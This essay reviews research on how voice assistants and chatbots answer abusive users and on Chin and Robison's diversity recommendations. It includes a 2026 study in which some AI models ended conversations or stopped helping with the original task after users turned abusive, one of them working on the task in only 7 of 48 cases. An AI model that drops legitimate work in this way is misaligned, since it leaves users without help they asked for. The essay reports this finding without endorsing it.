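People who read abusive exchanges tend to prefer a polite refusal. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Cercas Curry and Rieser asked 472 online workers to rate how acceptable replies would be in a workplace. Polite refusals averaged 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 each for flirting and insulting the user back. Alexa gave polite refusals only 2% of the time and Cortana 17%. Men and women gave similar ratings, but people over 45 particularly disliked jokes.

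De Grazia and colleagues found that when a user asked an assistant to take off its clothes, women preferred a reply that called this sexual harassment, while men tended to prefer "I'm digital." The study had only 11 women and 11 men, so the difference may not hold in a larger group.

These ratings show which replies sound right to an onlooker, but they don't measure what abusive users do next. The best evidence on that comes from Li and colleagues. Between May and August 2020, their chatbot detected offensive remarks from Alexa users and answered in one of several ways. They then counted how many conversations contained another offensive remark.

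| Reply | Conversations with another offense |
|---|---|
| Asks why the user said it | 95.2% |
| Politely avoids the subject | 91.8% |
| Objects, then changes the subject | 47.1% |
| Politely avoids, then changes the subject | 46.6% |
| Sympathizes, then changes the subject | 43.2% |

Changing the subject with a question, such as who the user's favorite musician was, roughly halved repeat offenses. This may be partly because a question gives people something else to say. Objecting worked no better than polite avoidance, but Li and colleagues never tested an objection on its own.

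This result complicates Chin and Robison's preference for firm, negative replies. Changing the subject matters more than a reprimand for ending the abuse, but saying nothing about the offense may be a mistake if the goal is to teach users what is acceptable. Li and colleagues warn that users could conclude that such remarks go unnoticed in real life. Objecting and then changing the subject seems the best compromise, since it tells users the remark is unacceptable and leads to almost no more repeat offenses than changing the subject alone.

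Lima and Morisseau fear that voice assistants would provoke a backlash by scolding users. They mention an Alexa feature, launched in Italy in 2024, that explains why an abusive comment is sexist. The nearly equal rates for objecting and avoiding are evidence against a strong backlash, at least within one conversation. But the chatbot objected mildly and also changed the subject, so a lecture could still get a worse response.

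Zeng and colleagues found that users were hostile in 3.16% of the messages that followed a chatbot's apology and 1.66% of the others. Hostility was also more common after refusals. These findings don't show that apologies or refusals cause abuse, because chatbots tend to apologize when they have failed and to refuse when a user is already asking for something forbidden. The finding about apologies still gives companies a reason to avoid the apologetic manner that Fessler disliked in Google Home.

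### Replies from newer AI models

Newer AI models generate their replies instead of following a script, and they differ widely in how they handle abuse. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in July 2026 with general insults rather than sexual harassment. Each conversation began with a harmless request, such as help with code, and escalated to sustained abuse by the fifth message.

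Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the conversation in half of its 48 final replies and never objected to the user's tone. Claude Fable 5 objected to the tone in 47 of 48 and always remained open to helping further, but worked on the task in only 7. Grok 4.5 objected in three quarters of its final replies and kept working in 92%.

Several of these models therefore object far more readily than the assistants Fessler tested. But Guey and colleagues used written prompts and no real users, so their results don't show which reply would calm anyone down. They also don't show how the models would respond to a sexual compliment, which the 2020 assistants handled worst.

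### Recognizing abuse fairly

An assistant can object to harassment only if it correctly recognizes what the user said. Chin and Robison caution that systems that reject abusive speech must work equally well for different groups of users. They cite Allison Koenecke and colleagues, who tested common speech recognition systems and found a 16-percentage-point gap in accuracy between Black and white speakers.

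A transcription error could make an assistant miss real harassment or reprimand someone who said nothing offensive. Koenecke and colleagues measured how accurately the systems transcribed speech, so we can't infer from the 16-point gap how often either would happen. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that ordinary recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders, and a false accusation of harassment would presumably feel worse.

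A filter that looks for offensive words can flag harmless messages even when the transcript is perfect. Gendered Innovations gives the example of drag queens who write "love you, bitch" affectionately and whose posts a filter treats as hateful. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample of messages that their word filter had flagged as insults and found that only 30% were insults aimed at the chatbot. An assistant that reprimanded users on that basis would usually be wrong, so a company needs more accurate detection as it makes its replies firmer.

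## Workforce diversity, the policy recommendations and the paper's reception

Chin and Robison blame the female default voices and the weak replies to harassment partly on the people who build voice assistants. In their Brookings paper, they argue that anyone assessing a bot should also look at who designed it, including how diverse the team is and what biases its members may have. They cite a 2019 report from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, in which Sarah Myers West and colleagues described how algorithms can become a "feedback loop" based on their developers' experiences and demographics. Chin and Robison's example is the "Malcolm Ten" error in Google Maps, which Ruha Benjamin blamed on homogeneous teams.

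The software presumably read the X in Malcolm X's name as the Roman numeral for ten, as it would be in the name of a king or a pope. A Black engineer might have caught the mistake in testing, but so might anyone who asked for directions to Malcolm X Boulevard, and we can't infer from one error which teams would have missed it.

The claim about teams can mean that developers put their own prejudices into a product, or that similar people overlook mistakes that a more varied group would notice. Robison makes both claims in a follow-up commentary for Brookings, writing that biases in technology often "reflect the composition of their creators" and that homogeneous teams leave gaps. The best available experiment supports only the claim about overlooked mistakes.

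### Women in AI work

Women held 16.6% of Google's technical roles worldwide in 2014 and 23.6% in 2020. At that pace, they would hold half of those roles in about 2043. Their share of Google's whole workforce rose only slightly over the same years, from 30.6% to 32.0%.

When Chin and Robison wrote, about 18.7% of software developers in the United States were women. Women earned 19.9% of the country's bachelor's degrees in engineering in 2015, up from 19.3% in 2006. The share of women was slightly higher among Google's technical staff than among American software developers, although Google's figure is global. This suggests that hiring practices are only part of the problem, which is presumably why Chin and Robison also make recommendations about education.

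More recently, in a 2026 article on the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) website, Ramona Vijeyarasa put women at 22% of AI professionals worldwide. Glover quotes 12% for AI researchers in 2018. Because "professionals" covers many more jobs than "researchers," the two figures don't show that women's share nearly doubled. Neither figure measures the share of women among the people who choose Siri's voice or write Alexa's lines, the group that matters most to Chin and Robison's argument.

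### Whether teams pass on their biases

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether a team's makeup affects the bias of what it builds. They recruited about 400 machine learning engineers, most from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's math scores from the biographical details on a job application, then ran it on 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

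Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned engineers to four groups. One group got training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, and another got representative data. A third got the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got both of these and a short paper on how to correct the problem. To measure bias, the researchers compared the predictions for candidates who differed only in gender.

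Most of the bias came from the flawed data. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased code if they were women, belonged to a minority, or showed little implicit bias on a psychological test about gender and careers.

However, engineers of the same gender tended to make similar mistakes. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions canceled some of the errors that remained when two men's predictions were averaged, making the result more accurate. The experiment supports Chin and Robison's case for mixed teams, but for a different reason than the one they emphasize. A woman on the team helps because her mistakes differ from her colleagues', not because she is less biased.

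Only 29% of the engineers were women and about 5% were Black or Latino, so the experiment could have missed modest differences, especially by race. The engineers also worked alone, and the "teams" were averages that Cowgill and colleagues calculated afterwards, whereas a company can't average opinions about whether its assistant should sound like a woman. Predicting math scores is also very different from writing a reply to a sexual remark, where bias would come more from the writer's judgment than from a dataset.

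Companies attribute their assistants' voices to data and customers rather than to their teams. According to Glover, Google said it launched its assistant with a woman's voice in 2016 because it had trained its speech systems mainly on women's recordings. Within months, its researchers had a method that needed less data and could produce a realistic masculine voice. Amazon said in 2017 it had chosen Alexa's voice after feedback from customers and internal focus groups. These explanations are convenient for the companies, but Google's fits well with Cowgill and colleagues' finding about flawed data.

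Customers' preferences also matter, as Chin and Robison concede. Moradbakhti, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022), in *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?*, found that men preferred a voice assistant that fit the female stereotype, while women preferred one that went against it. If male developers share that preference, a mostly male company that tests voices on its own staff would tend to pick the stereotypical one. This is a guess, but it is probably the most plausible way for a team's makeup to affect a default voice.

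### Diversity and profit

Chin and Robison add that diverse teams can be good for profits. They cite a 2015 study by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that companies in the top quarter for gender or ethnic diversity were more likely to earn above-average returns for their industry. McKinsey also found that each 10% increase in the racial diversity of a company's leadership was associated with 0.8% higher earnings.

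Later attempts to reproduce this have failed. Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, repeated McKinsey's tests of racial and ethnic diversity on the companies in the S&P 500 at the end of 2019 and found no statistically significant link between the diversity of executives and financial performance.

They also argue that McKinsey reversed cause and effect. Hand told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that McKinsey measured financial performance over three to four years and executives' diversity only at the end. McKinsey's results may therefore show that profitable companies find the time to diversify. Chicago Booth reports that further research did not support the business case for gender diversity.

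Green and Hand studied American companies while McKinsey's sample was global, so their study was not an exact replication, and the lack of a correlation between diversity and profit doesn't mean that diversity costs companies money. Both studies looked at executives rather than engineers, so they provide little evidence about whether a mixed team makes a better assistant. Chin and Robison's argument about bias doesn't require diversity to raise profits. But their recommendations rely heavily on companies acting voluntarily, and companies have less reason to do so if diversity isn't profitable.

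### The four recommendations

Chin and Robison group their proposals under four headings. They assign most of the work under the first two to companies and divide the rest among employers, universities and governments.

| Recommendation | Who would have to act | A part specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Industry standards for the humanization of AI | Companies, with academics, civil society and civil liberties groups | Agreed definitions of types of voice and of harassment of bots |
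| Published data on teams and products | Companies | Staff numbers by job, gender, race and location, including AI development |
| Fewer barriers to STEM education | Universities and governments | Courses on AI bias in the STEM curriculum |
| Workplace and wider social policy | Employers and governments | Gender-neutral or non-binary options on government documents |

The most concrete of the standards' ten elements are definitions of "female," "male," "gender-neutral," "gender-ambiguous" and "non-binary" voices, with guidance on when to use each. Chin and Robison also want the standards to define the sexual harassment of a bot and specify how the bot should reply, after an analysis of what happens when it says nothing, objects or offers a helpline. Another element is achievable targets for how accurately assistants recognize speech, including harassment, perhaps with an independent review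 board to confirm companies' reported figures. Other elements, such as "consideration of current societal norms," are so loose that any company could claim to comply.

One element of the proposed industry standard is "mandates for companies to build diverse developer teams." It is unclear how these would work, since an industry standard usually binds only the companies that adopt it. Robison repeats the call for mandates in her commentary without saying who would impose or enforce them.

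Besides data on staff numbers, Chin and Robison ask companies to publish their market research on voices, including the methods and the makeup of the researcher and participant groups. This is sensible because the results can depend on what participants are asked. In early results that Weizi Liu reports in *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations*, people preferred a female agent as an option but rated it less favorably than a male one. A company that asked only which voice people wanted would have missed the lower ratings.

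Chin-Rothmann and Robison also want companies to use their own records to show whether people change their questions or behavior depending on an assistant's apparent gender. This is the paper's most valuable proposal because it would partly test the central claim, although a company's records can't show how its users later treat women.

### What became of the recommendations

There is little sign of an industry-wide standard. Brennan and Cheong describe how designers who wanted to compare male and female versions of an AI facilitator in 2026 had to supply their own criteria. Stanford's Gendered Innovations project advises designers to involve a diverse group of users in their research, but companies are free to ignore this advice. Amazon's guidelines specify that Alexa has no gender, but that rule covers only one product.

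Some of the proposed definitions would be hard to write. Accenture Labs and the speech company CereProc launched a non-binary synthetic voice called Sam in 2020. They surveyed non-binary people and used their recordings and feedback to choose its pitch, intonation and wording. But Andreea Danielescu of Accenture told Glover that "there isn't one nonbinary voice." About 50 parties, many of them researchers, had used Sam by the end of 2022. Chin and Robison asked for this kind of corporate contribution to research, though the companies started the project independently of them.

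In 2020 Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft released general figures on the gender and race of their workforces, and Chin and Robison wanted them to publish more detail. The US government has since moved toward collecting less of this data. On July 21, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual demographic reports it has required from large private employers since 1966. The requirement covers companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50, according to Olson and Savage (2026) in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. The proposal then went to 30 days of public comment before a final decision.

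These reports use broad job categories, so they never showed who works on voice assistants. Olson (2026), in *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting*, still describes the change as a loss of public visibility into the makeup of large companies. Companies could still publish figures voluntarily, but they have less reason to if they no longer have to compile them for the government.

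Companies have not released their records of user behavior. Lima and Morisseau, who doubt that abuse of assistants does much harm, ask technology companies to work with researchers on this data. Since people who think the abuse is harmful want the same evidence, there is a strong case for releasing it in some anonymized form.

The proposals on education are harder to follow up because many are for research or encouragement. For example, Chin and Robison suggest that universities explore free child care for students who are parents, and that governments research whether child care, transportation or cash transfers would raise enrollment. Their call for courses on AI bias is more definite, but Cowgill and colleagues' experiment gives it only mixed support. Reminders about bias made the engineers' predictions more accurate but not less biased. The technical guide reduced bias among engineers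 who understood it, but most did not follow its advice.

Chin and Robison want employers to remove gendered language and unnecessary requirements from job advertisements, and to divide administrative work equally. They cite Society of Women Engineers data in which 30% of women who had left engineering gave the workplace climate as a reason. Conditions still seem poor. Lima and Morisseau cite a 2023 survey by the Fawcett Society, a British women's rights charity, in which 72% of women in technology roles said they had experienced sexism at work. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so they can't show whether conditions have improved since 2020.

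### Law and the case for mandates

Current law mostly does not regulate gender stereotyping by voice assistants. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires risk assessments for others that it classes as high-risk. Vijeyarasa reads the Act as leaving most assistants outside the high-risk class, and as banning an assistant that distorted people's behavior and promoted dangerous conduct, but not one that merely stereotyped women or made abuse seem normal. Canada requires gender-based impact assessments for government systems but not for private companies, and Australia has signaled that it will rely on its existing laws.

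Vijeyarasa wants legislation that treats gendered harm as high-risk, makes companies assess it and prove that they have minimized it, and punishes those that fail. Vijeyarasa argues that voluntary codes can't change entrenched norms. There is some support for this, since companies have had six years to publish the market research that Chin and Robison asked for. A legal duty to assess products would also apply to every company, so no firm would lose customers by acting first.

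The first argument against mandates is that the evidence of harm is weak. Lima and Morisseau warn that companies could spend a lot of money on a problem that may not exist instead of on sexism in their own workplaces. They also suspect that firms would welcome rewriting a few replies as an easy way to look feminist. These objections mainly concern pressure over how assistants reply to abuse, and they are compatible with Chin and Robison's recommendations on careers. Liu adds that a ban on female personas might also mean giving up the rapport and empathy that people associate with them.

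A mandate for diverse teams is harder to defend than any other mandate. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that even reporting demographic data may encourage employers to discriminate, and that worry applies more strongly to a rule about who is on a team. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race or sex, so an American company couldn't comply with the mandate simply by choosing candidates on those grounds. Cowgill and colleagues' results also suggest that better data would reduce bias more reliably than changing staff.

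Mandatory disclosure is easier to justify because it would not require companies to adopt any particular voice, and it could provide the evidence needed to support a stricter law. Companies would, however, lose some privacy and have to put in some effort. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against ending the EEOC's reports, took a similar view of workforce data, which the agency has used to set its priorities and inform some investigations.

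### Reception

Giampiero Massolo and John R. Allen gave the chapter one sentence in their introduction to Rugge's volume, as an example of what happens when AI lacks proper regulation, even in "seemingly domestic settings." They wrote that society's tendency to assign gender to objects reinforces gender bias, and did not mention development teams.

Robison's commentary, which Brookings published in December 2020, makes stronger claims than the paper. Robison writes that the four big assistants control "all but one percent" of the market, whereas the paper put their share of US smartphone assistants at 92.4%. Robison also writes that research has shown that diverse teams produce better products, and leaves out the paper's concession about consumers' preferences. Read alone, the commentary gives a simpler account, in which technology companies are the main source of the bias.

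A post by Encode Justice, an advocacy group concerned with AI, goes further still, citing the paper for the claim that gendered bots result from "wildly non-diverse teams" of almost always white, cisgender men. Chin and Robison do say that the industry lacks diversity, but their figures don't support "almost always." The post also says that 92.4% of all voice assistants default to a female-sounding voice, which seems to be a misreading of the market-share figure. It puts women at 6% of software developers, about a third of the share that Chin and Robison report. It calls bringing women into development teams and giving them equitable opportunities a "simple" solution, whereas Chin and Robison thought change was necessary across much of society.

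Liu and Glover use the paper more narrowly, as a record of what the products were like in 2020, the subject on which its evidence is strongest. Liu cites it only to show that Siri, Alexa and Cortana had female voices mainly or by default, and relies on other sources for the possible harm. Glover repeats several of the 2020 replies to harassment as evidence that companies had improved their assistants, and credits the test to Brookings without naming Chin or Robison.

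The paper seems to have drawn no direct published rebuttal. Lima and Morisseau come closest in substance, but they criticize the wider debate that followed Fessler's test and the UNESCO report. The "Chin" they cite is a different researcher, who studied how a conversational agent should respond to verbal abuse.
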